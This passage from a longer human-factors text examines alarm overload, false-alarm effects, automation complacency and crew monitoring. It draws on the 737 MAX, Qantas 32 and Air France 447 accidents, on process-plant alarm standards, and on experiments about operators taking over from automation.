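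However, the calculation assumes that the crew act on every alert. Suppose that, after thousands of false alarms, they act on only half. With the system in the first row, they would then act on about 48 of the 100 hazards, fewer than the 58 they would act on if they had the system in the third row and trusted it. In 1985, Robert Sorkin and David Woods analysed the alarm and the person as two detectors working in sequence. They showed that the best threshold for the alarm alone may not be the best for the two together.

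### How people respond to unreliable alerts

Experiments confirm that people respond less often to alarms that have often been false. In a 1995 study by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, participants had to respond to alarms while doing a demanding task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the participants roughly matched their response rate to that percentage, so those with mostly false alarms ignored most of them. The other 10% or so tended to respond to all the alarms or none. The participants were students with little at stake, and even the least reliable alarms were far more trustworthy than one that is right 2% of the time.

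Researchers use "compliance" for acting when an alert sounds and "reliance" for assuming that all is well when it doesn't. In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested the expectation that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. They had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system faults. Misses mainly reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both and did more harm to overall performance. This is some evidence against lowering the alert threshold whenever in doubt.

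Also in 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids. They estimated that when an aid was less than about 70% reliable, people did worse with it than without it. That figure is easy to misapply because reliability here includes correct silences as well as correct alerts. The system in the base-rate example classifies about 95% of events correctly, well above 70%, but 98% of its alerts are false. Overall accuracy and the share of alerts that are correct differ less in experiments, where faults are usually far more frequent than in real work.

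Professionals may keep responding to true alerts even when many alerts are false. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined about 500 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Overall, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. Many had already told an aircraft to turn or change height before the alert appeared. They could check each alert against the traffic on their screens, which probably protected them from dismissing true ones. An operator who cannot quickly check an alert, such as a person who must approve an AI agent's action without seeing the reasons for it, lacks that protection.

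### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019. On each flight, the crew faced several alerts at once, all caused by one wrong sensor reading.

The sensor measured angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the angle became too large by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later if the reading was still high. A high reading from just one of the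 aircraft's two sensors was enough to activate it.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which drew on the preliminary accident reports, examines how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, trim against it at once and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That procedure includes moving two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Based on these assumptions, which were consistent with FAA guidance, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

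Boeing checked the classification with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, and the pilots could notice the nose dropping, the controls getting heavier and the trim wheel turning beside them. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this movement, so the pilots did not get the other alerts that the failure would set off. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

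The Lion Air crew's alerts began as the aircraft left the ground. The captain's control column started to vibrate, warning of a stall. His airspeed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's, and each disagreement set off an alert. The first officer asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude, and later their speed. MCAS activated only after the crew retracted the flaps, first pushing the nose down for 10 seconds. It then pushed the nose down more than 20 times over about the last six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully reverse.

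These alerts directed the crew to the wrong problem. Pilots normally respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, but this crew needed to stop the aircraft from lowering it. The speed and altitude alerts had their own checklists. No message identified the faulty sensor. Boeing had intended to provide an alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which the Lion Air aircraft did not have.

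A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain used the cutout switches, turned them back on, saw the problem return and switched them off again. The crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, went through three checklists and continued with manual trim. The column vibrated for the whole flight. Their success shows that pilots could recover from the failure, but this crew responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed.

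The Ethiopian crew also had the column vibration, the disagreement alerts and a general caution signal. After the second nose-down movement they discussed the cutout switches, which were the right procedure, and apparently used them soon afterwards. By then the aircraft was too far out of trim for the procedure to work as expected, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder showed the electric trim working again, which suggests that someone had switched it back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

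The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several alerts would affect pilots' responses. It compared the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which blocked airspeed sensors led to a succession of failure messages. French investigators found that those messages did not help the crew diagnose the blockage or connect it with the right procedure.

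The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Three concerned existing aircraft: Boeing should reassess the MAX with all possible alerts included, other manufacturers should do the same for their large aircraft, and the FAA should notify foreign regulators. Two called for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for rules and guidance that require those methods. The last two called for design standards for systems that direct a crew to the most important action, and for aircraft to have these systems. The NTSB was particularly concerned that FAA guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond correctly, without clear direction on how to consider multiple alerts.

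The alerting rule already required alerts to be understandable when several occur together. But the MAX was a new version of an older aircraft, and *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing had persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from parts of the rule on grounds of cost. The FAA let the MAX return to service in late 2020 after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once for each high reading. Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement alert work on every MAX.

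Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. From 27 December 2022, the act barred the FAA from certifying a large aircraft unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew prioritise their actions. Two further versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification then. Boeing argued that pilots who flew several versions were safer with the same alerts in all of them, and Congress exempted designs whose applications predated the act. In return, Congress required the MAX to have another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. The deadlines for fitting these to existing aircraft depend on when the FAA certifies the largest version, the MAX 10.

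In August 2024 the FAA replaced its 1988 circular on safety assessments, which contained some of the guidance that the NTSB had criticised. The FAA still lists its 2010 circular on alerts as active. That circular advises manufacturers to evaluate alerts both separately and in combination, but a test like Boeing's can still miss the problem if it starts with the final malfunction instead of the fault that caused it.

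### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010 a Qantas Airbus A380 suffered far more damage than either MAX and still landed safely. Four minutes after take-off from Singapore, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments cut about 650 wires and damaged the fuel, hydraulic, electrical, braking and flight control systems. The *Qantas A380 Accident Report*, by Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, describes how the crew dealt with the messages that followed.

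The A380's electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM) shows failures in order of importance, with the checklist for each. One pilot reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it complete, and both pilots have to confirm some of the switches. The first message was about an overheated turbine, and many others soon followed. The captain flew the aircraft, with the autopilot still working, and told the first officer to start the procedures.

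Three more pilots were in the cockpit: a second officer, a captain training to examine other pilots, and the captain supervising that training. The five had flown about 72,000 hours between them. While the others continued with the messages, the second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage. A Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out the tail camera's view, which showed fuel leaking from the left wing. A crew of two could not easily have spared a pilot to check the damage from the cabin.

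The crew also gave themselves time. They had plenty of fuel and could still control the aircraft, so they asked to circle near the airport and regularly reviewed that decision. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes. The recorded data suggest that they reached the end of the first list after about 36 minutes, then spent longer working out which systems they still had. They landed an hour and three quarters after the engine failed, and nobody on board was hurt.

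Airbus told the investigators that every message reflected a real condition on the aircraft, so better sensors would not have prevented the flood of messages. Some messages were still of little use. An advisory about low oil in the damaged engine kept returning after the crew had shut that engine down. Fuel procedures the crew had already completed reappeared when they reset the fuel computer. The crew also doubted a message about the hydraulic system on the undamaged side and spent time checking other displays before trusting it.

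A senior member of the cabin crew made an emergency call to report the damage, and the call sounded a horn in the cockpit. The five pilots, though experienced, took the horn for another ECAM alert and cancelled it. The ATSB found that the horn and its light were not noticeable enough in the circumstances, although the delay did no harm.

The extra pilots alone do not explain the result. The autopilot kept working, the aircraft remained controllable, and the crew could work through the messages in order because no failure required a response within seconds. The MAX crews were struggling with the controls throughout and had only minutes. Qantas 32 is good evidence that more people and more time help in an emergency, but it does not show that two pilots would have failed, or that five would have saved either MAX.

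### Alarm limits in process plants

Operators of refineries, chemical plants and power stations face the same problem, and their industries, unlike aviation, have set numerical targets for alarm rates. The two main documents are EEMUA 191, a guide that a British association of equipment users first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2, a standard that the International Society of Automation published in 2009 and revised in 2016. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message that requires no action should therefore not be an alarm, whereas a cockpit advisory may require only awareness.

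EEMUA 191 gives these benchmarks for the number of alarms that one operator receives:

| Situation | Alarms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |
| Normal running | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running | 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| Normal running | More than 1 a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
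| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |

ISA-18.2 sets a similar target of about 150 alarms a day and puts the most an operator can manage at about 300. It defines an alarm flood as starting when there are more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ending when the rate falls below 5 in 10 minutes. A plant should spend less than about 1% of its time in floods. Both documents also recommend giving about 5% of alarms the top priority, 15% the middle priority and 80% the lowest, because a high priority is meaningless if most alarms have it.

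An explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994 did much to prompt this work. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, then commissioned Bransby and Jenkinson to survey alarm systems in British plants. Their 1998 report, based on site visits and operator questionnaires, provided much of the evidence for EEMUA 191.

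The benchmarks therefore rest mainly on surveys, incidents and expert judgement, and no experiment established that operators begin to fail at the eleventh alarm. Calculating how much of an operator's time alarms take up suggests that the benchmarks are reasonable. If each alarm takes two minutes to handle, one every 10 minutes takes up 20% of the operator's time, one every 5 minutes takes up 40%, and one every 2 minutes takes up all of it. Ten alarms in 10 minutes would take 20 minutes to handle. The benchmarks would be far too strict if each alarm took 10 seconds. If each took 15 minutes, as a complicated fault might, even one every 10 minutes would be too many.

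A plant could meet the daily target of 150 alarms even if 100 of them came in one ten-minute flood. A manager can also improve the figures by deleting alarms that operators need. The counts are best for finding where to look, and someone still has to decide whether the operator needs to act on each alarm.

### Suppressing, grouping, ranking and delaying alerts

Designers have four main ways to reduce the load from alerts. Each can hide or postpone something that the operator needs to know.

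Suppression withholds an alert when it would be useless or distracting. The A380 divides each flight into 12 phases and holds back many messages during take-off and the initial climb, when the pilots should not be reading about minor faults. The danger is that the system may identify the conditions incorrectly. After Qantas 32 landed, one engine kept running because the crew's controls could no longer stop it. The last phase begins only after all the engines have stopped, so ECAM continued to withhold messages that it would normally have displayed by then. A suppressed alert should therefore come back when conditions change, and the crew should be able to see which alerts they have suppressed themselves.

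Grouping replaces several messages with one. The FAA distinguishes an "umbrella" message, which covers alerts with a common cause, from a "collector" message, which covers similar alerts with different causes. An umbrella message such as "engine shutdown" can stand for the loss of that engine's generator, hydraulic pump and air supply, while a collector message such as "doors" can mean that several doors are open. An umbrella message saves the crew from working out the cause, and one that identified the angle-of-attack sensor might have helped the MAX crews. But the software has to get the cause right. On Qantas 32, a program that attributed every hydraulic fault to the burst engine would have hidden the pump trouble on the other wing. The crew should be able to open a group and see the alerts in it.

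Ranking alerts determines which one the crew see first without removing any, but it relies on the alerts being true. On the MAX, an ordinary ranking would have put the false stall warning near the top because a real stall is so urgent. Less important messages may also drop off the bottom of the screen, and new ones can interrupt work in progress. On Qantas 32, a brief fire warning displaced the overheat procedure, which then restarted its 30-second wait. A designer can reduce these risks by marking where the crew left off and showing how many messages are out of view.

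A delay makes the system wait until a reading has stayed beyond the threshold for a set time, or for several readings in a row. This works very well against random errors. If the system in the base-rate example required two independent readings before giving an alert, it would detect 90 of the 100 hazards instead of 95, but false alarms would fall from 4,995 to about 250. More than a quarter of its alerts would then be real, compared with 2% before. A delay does not help when a sensor is stuck on a wrong value, as on the MAX, because the second reading repeats the first one's error. It can also hide a real but brief signal. On Qantas 32, a five-second delay would have kept the crew from seeing a fire warning that lasted two seconds, although there really was a fire in the engine's casing.

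## Keeping the monitor able to notice a failure and take over

Alerts help only with faults that the alerting system can detect. If it misses one, the operator has to notice the problem unaided, work out what is happening and take over. People often fail to notice a fault when the automation usually works and they have other tasks to do.

### The 1993 complacency experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first experiment. Its 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off, and supervise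 a computer that monitored four gauges, all at the same time.

In every ten-minute block, 16 faults pushed a gauge out of range. The computer usually detected the fault, lit a red warning and fixed the gauge. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The researchers told participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

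For half of the participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 of the 16 for some and 9 of the 16 for others. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone did twelve blocks over four sessions, and the computer detected no faults in the last two blocks.

Both groups began at a similar level. From the second block on, people whose computer varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults it missed, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. The averages usually quoted from the published version are 82% with varying reliability and 33% with constant reliability. After the computer stopped working, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group. People whose computer always caught 9 faults did no better than those whose computer always caught 14, although they had far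 more evidence that it made mistakes.

In the other 1993 experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the faults the computer missed, whether or not its reliability varied. The poor monitoring therefore depended on having other work to do. This may explain why two FAA researchers, Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone, had found no such effect in 1989, when a computer helped people look for conflicts in a simulated air traffic task.

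A person can miss a fault without being complacent. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that even someone who looks as often as is sensible will miss some faults, so researchers need to compare how often people look with how often they should. In the 1993 task, someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the faults that lasted ten seconds, while someone who glanced every 12 seconds would catch about 83%. A moderate difference in how often people looked could explain the whole gap between the groups. But the people who caught more faults did not do measurably worse at the joystick or fuel tasks. The others could apparently have looked more often without doing much worse at those tasks, which makes it harder to defend their neglect of the gauges as a sensible use of attention.

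In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues made the comparison Moray had asked for. They found that people checked fewer readings before accepting a computer's diagnosis of a fault than were needed to confirm it.

In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman reported that air traffic controllers were better at spotting a conflict without an aid than with one that failed to report it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone does not eliminate it.

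### What pilots think about while monitoring

In *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York. An experimenter interrupted each pilot eight times, about every two minutes, to ask whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally (such as what to do next), or something else, such as dinner. The pilots could let the computer plan and fly the descent or choose each altitude and speed themselves. In both cases, the computer steered the aircraft along the route.

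| Situation when asked | Answers | Task at hand | Flight in general | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot choosing each altitude | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Computer managing the descent | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing an assigned altitude or speed | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the assigned altitude and speed | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Someone using the automation's controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
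| Nobody using them | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

With more automation, pilots thought more about the rest of the flight, as the automation's designers had hoped, and their minds did not wander more. But with either kind of automation, their minds wandered more when the flight was going well. This suggests that more reliable automation could leave its monitors less attentive.

The pilots chose how much automation to use, so those who used more may have differed in other ways or been in easier situations. They also knew they were being observed, and the arrival was short and busy. Casner and Schooler thought pilots' minds would wander considerably more on a long flight.

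Mind-wandering does no harm when there is nothing to notice, so Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, recorded whether pilots made the standard spoken call as the aircraft neared each assigned altitude. Sixteen airline pilots acted as pilot monitoring in a 747 simulator on two arrivals and one approach. They missed 35 of 142 calls (25%), and only one pilot made all nine of their calls.

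Pilots who were talking or using equipment when a call was due made it 42% of the time, compared with 82% for pilots doing neither. However, pilots with no other visible task accounted for 20 of the 35 missed calls, so removing every interruption would still have left more than half of the misses.

Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 36% of the time. Approaches had gaps between the altitudes at which pilots had to make calls, and mind-wandering was associated with successful calls, apparently because pilots let their thoughts drift after making one. Arrivals had no such gaps, but pilots' minds still wandered, and they missed calls. Pilots seemed able to wait for a gap before letting their attention drift, but unable to stay attentive throughout when there were no gaps.

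Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, the pilots did not perform worse over time. But each watch lasted only about 16 minutes and was often interrupted by other duties, so the result is weak evidence about performance during hours of uneventful cruise. The other pilot was working for the experimenters and did not volunteer help, whereas in a normal crew the pilot flying might have noticed some of the missed altitudes.

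### The trade-off between routine work and failures

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or took on later stages. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system that recommends a turn is therefore more automated than one that only displays traffic.

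Too few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently one ranking follows another. It runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to +1 (identical).

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
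| Performance on other tasks at the same time | 8 | +0.29 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation usually improved routine performance, but people tended to do worse when they had to take over. Whether it also lowered workload is less certain, because the average reduction fell just short of statistical significance and workload rose strongly in two of the 12 experiments. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on drivers' workload as mixed too.

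The tau values show how consistently performance got worse, but not by how much. A value of −0.34 could come from takeovers that were a second slower or from takeovers that ended in a crash.

Onnasch and colleagues found the greatest danger when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for takeover. They suggested that choosing an action helps people keep track of the situation, and they advised keeping operators involved in decisions where a takeover matters. However, their figures for the individual experiments show that the −0.90 can come from only two of the six, both by groups that included Manzey and Onnasch. The advice is plausible, but the −0.90 is weak evidence for it.

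The trade-off also has critics. David Kaber, who had run some of the 18 experiments, questioned how useful levels of automation are to designers and noted that individual experiments often disagree. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, go further. They argue that complex technology differs in kind from simple technology, and they doubt that data from such experiments can predict performance in a complex system. In 15 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students or other novices. In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that the expected trade-off did not appear when professional operators worked in a realistic nuclear plant simulator.

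In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied to Kaber that the trade-off model could be simplified or extended to meet some of his concerns. Wickens and Kaber agree more than they appear to about what a designer should do. Someone adding automation to a control room cannot predict the effects of a failure from averaged laboratory results, and has to make the automation fail in a realistic simulator to see how the actual operators cope.

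### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with three pilots, so that one could rest. Early the next morning, ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed, and the automation disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the aircraft manually. It crashed into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

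France's accident investigator, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012. It reconstructed the events from the flight data and cockpit voice recorders, which searchers had recovered from the seabed in 2011. Times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:02 | The captain leaves to rest. Two co-pilots remain, with the less experienced one flying. |
| 2:08 | The crew turn slightly left to avoid weather, then slow down for turbulence. |
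| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The pilot flying takes over, corrects a roll and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 2:10:16 onwards | The pilots say they have lost the speed readings. The pilot monitoring reads out messages in a disorganised way, notices the climb and tells his colleague to go down. The climb slows but does not stop. |
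| About 2:10:35 | A valid speed returns to the left-hand display, which had been wrong for 29 seconds. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full power and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| Just after 2:11 | The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet, 3,000 feet above its cruising altitude, and begins to fall. |
| About 2:11:40 | The captain returns. The stall warning stops around this time, while the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
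| About 2:12 | Both co-pilots say they have no valid displays. The pilot flying then lowers the nose for a short time, and the stall warning returns. |
| 2:13:40 | The pilot flying says that he has been holding the nose fully up for some time. The captain tells him not to climb. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end. |

The stall warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall because the computer rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots. The pilot had silenced the warning by wrongly holding the nose up. When the pilot correctly lowered it, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again.

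The recordings show the pilots' control inputs, the warnings that sounded and what the pilots said. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning or called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to hold a known nose angle and power setting. The investigation also found that neither had trained at high altitude for that procedure or for flying by hand.

The BEA could only infer the pilots' state of mind. It attributed the first large control movements to startle, and thought the pilot flying then became absorbed in controlling the roll. It considered several reasons why the crew might not have recognised the stall: they had rarely heard the warning, its first brief soundings might have seemed false, and they might have mistaken the shaking for a sign of excessive speed. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the display, also reappeared at times, showing a command to climb.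 The pilot flying may have followed it, but the recordings are not enough to confirm that.

No instrument measured the crew's workload. The crew read messages in a disorganised way and did not respond to a loud warning. Both are consistent with overload, as is the BEA's account of a crew who lost their grasp of the situation. But a pilot who was not overloaded could make the same control inputs if he believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control, so the sensor failure alone was not more than a crew could handle. Surprise, missing training, misleading cues and overload probably reinforced one another, and the report provides no way to separate their effects.

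The accident differs from the complacency experiments because the autopilot signaled that it had disconnected and the pilots noticed at once. But they had trouble understanding the aircraft they had just taken over, so a more vigilant crew might have done no better without better information or training.

### The 1996 FAA report and section 25.1302

The FAA began a broad review of automated cockpits around 1994. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was landing at Nagoya, Japan, when the first officer accidentally switched on the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew pushed the nose down to continue the landing while the autopilot adjusted the stabiliser to raise it. The aircraft eventually pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

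In June 1996, an FAA team that included European regulators and academic advisers published *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, based on accidents, incident reports and interviews with manufacturers, airlines and pilots. The team found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and in their situation awareness. Pilots did not always understand what the automation could do or which mode it was in, and they disagreed about how much automation to use in unusual situations. The team attributed these weaknesses to the whole aviation system, not just to pilots or particular aircraft, and made 51 recommendations on design, training and regulation.

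American and European specialists then drafted a design rule together. EASA adopted it in 2007 as section 25.1302 of its certification standard for large aircraft, and the FAA adopted a nearly identical section 25.1302 in 2013, 17 years after the report. A manufacturer has to show that trained pilots can safely do all the tasks for which the equipment is intended, using each system separately and together with the others. The rule has three main requirements:

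- **Usable information and controls.** The crew must have everything they need for the task in a clear form. They must be able to reach and use it as quickly and as often as the task demands, and see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it.
- **Predictable behaviour.** What the equipment does must be predictable and unambiguous wherever it matters to the operation, and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task.
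- **Means to manage errors.** As far as is practicable, the equipment must help the crew deal with the mistakes that can reasonably be expected in service. A display that shows a new route before the crew confirm it is one example. The requirement excludes slips of skill in flying by hand, as well as reckless or malicious acts.

The A330's design predated the rule. A stall warning that stops as the stall deepens would be hard to defend as predictable and unambiguous, and so would an autopilot that counteracts its pilots' inputs without alerting them, as happened at Nagoya. The rule gives evaluators grounds to object to such behaviour before an aircraft enters service, if someone thinks to test that combination of events. It does not require a manufacturer to show that a pilot will still be paying attention after six uneventful hours.

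### Four remedies and their evidence

Keeping the person active has the widest support. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave people a computer adviser for a navigation task, then made the adviser fail. People who had left all the decisions to it took longer to decide on their own and understood the situation less well than those who had been deciding all along. The trade-off analysis also supports keeping the person active, as does the finding that pilots' minds hardly wandered while someone was using the automation's controls.

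The activity has to concern whatever the person is monitoring. Radio calls and data entry kept the pilots in the callout study busy and made them miss altitudes. According to *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner found in 2006 that a brief conversation between pilots about where they were and where they were going reversed the loss of awareness that came with advanced navigation equipment. This is a far smaller change than taking automation away. The paper also mentions a proposal for automated systems to give pilots small tasks during quiet periods, but it reports no test of it.

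Showing what the automation is doing and will do next would have directly addressed the confusion at Nagoya. In 2007 Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee found that drivers relied on adaptive cruise control more appropriately when a display continuously showed how close it was to its limits. Studies with nuclear plant operators have also found that displays built around how the process works can improve awareness in unexpected situations. However, Onnasch and colleagues found no sign across their 18 experiments that better displays weakened the trade-off, though they had too few experiments to rule it out. A display also can't help someone who isn't looking at it, so this remedy is better suited to helping people understand a failure than to making them notice one.

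A third approach, adaptive automation, transfers tasks between person and machine as conditions change. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unwanted effects to designers' habit of fixing its type and level in advance. In principle, an adaptive system could take over the fuel task during a busy approach and hand it back in cruise, reducing both overload and underload.

The early evidence is encouraging but limited. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks for ten minutes between two periods of manual work, and repeated this cycle four times. People did better at joystick tracking while another task was automated, though this benefit shrank with practice. Taking the automated task back did no lasting harm to their performance. They reported only 25% to 50% of the small irregularities in the automation's work, depending on the task.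 Each group had only six people, and the automation changed on a fixed schedule rather than in response to their workload.

In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested adaptive automation as a remedy for complacency. Participants monitored the automation for about 40 minutes and caught few of its failures. The researchers then gave some of them manual control of the monitored task for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, this group caught significantly more failures than people who had not had a manual period. Scheduling periods of manual control is easier than building a system that responds to workload, because it requires no sensors to judge how busy the operator is. A workload-based system could also misread a heart rate or a pause and reassign tasks at the worst moment.

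People tend to miss rare events, and test failures make failures less rare for the person monitoring. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search artificial baggage images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. To address this problem, airport security companies use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they caught them. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people catch more of the rare ones, though people also raised more false alarms.

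The 1993 complacency experiments also support using test failures, since people kept checking the computer when its reliability varied. Frequent failures alone are not enough, because the group whose computer always missed 7 of 16 faults still failed to catch most of them. In Bahner's study, people who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not thoroughly enough.

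Unlike the other remedies, test failures can also be used to measure how well a monitor is doing. If real failures occur once a year, a manager cannot tell a good monitor from a poor one by waiting for them. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 realistic tests, the true detection rate is probably between about 70% and 87%. The tests have to resemble real failures, or people will learn to recognise the tests instead.

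Test failures also have to be safe to insert. A fake image of a gun in a suitcase disappears when the baggage screener responds, but a false airspeed reading in flight could cause an accident. Airlines can use simulators instead, but crews expect trouble there, so airlines learn more about how pilots handle a failure than about whether they would notice it at four in the morning on a real flight. A control centre could insert tests during real work if it recorded them in a hidden log, withdrew them as soon as a real fault appeared and never let a test trigger a physical action.

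## Procedures, training and rest

During a flight, the crew can manage their workload by changing when they do a task, who does it and whether they do it at all. Airlines make many of these choices in advance, because an overloaded pilot would struggle to reorganise the work.

Pilots learn to aviate, navigate and communicate, in that order. They keep control of the aircraft first, then make sure it is going the right way, and only then talk to anyone. A pilot who gets a radio call during a difficult turn should finish the turn before answering, because the controller can repeat the message.

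An American regulation that pilots call the sterile cockpit rule (section 121.542 of Title 14) bans unnecessary work during the busiest parts of a flight. It covers taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. eCFR's *Flight crewmember duties* (1981) lists examples of banned activities, such as ordering galley supplies, pointing out sights to passengers, filling in payroll records, eating and chatting. The rule applies to airlines as well as pilots, so an airline cannot require its crews to do paperwork during an approach.

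The FAA adopted the rule in 1981, explaining in *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* that such activities can distract the crew. An accident had shown the danger in 1974, when an Eastern Air Lines jet hit the ground short of the runway in fog at Charlotte, North Carolina, after its pilots chatted about politics and used cars during the approach. The crash killed 72 of the 82 people on board.

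Pilots may talk freely in cruise, which helps them stay awake, but a 2014 amendment bans personal use of phones and laptops at the controls throughout the flight. In 2009, two Northwest Airlines pilots absorbed in their laptops flew past Minneapolis, their destination, after more than an hour out of radio contact.

### Pilot flying and pilot monitoring

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". The FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003) recommended "pilot monitoring" instead, because research, accident data and pilots' own experience showed how much a flight depends on that person's monitoring. Under its 2017 replacement, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (AC 120-71B), the pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations from the intended path and intervenes if necessary. The circular is guidance, but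 a federal regulation, 14 CFR 121.544, requires a pilot who is at the controls but not flying to carry out the airline's monitoring duties.

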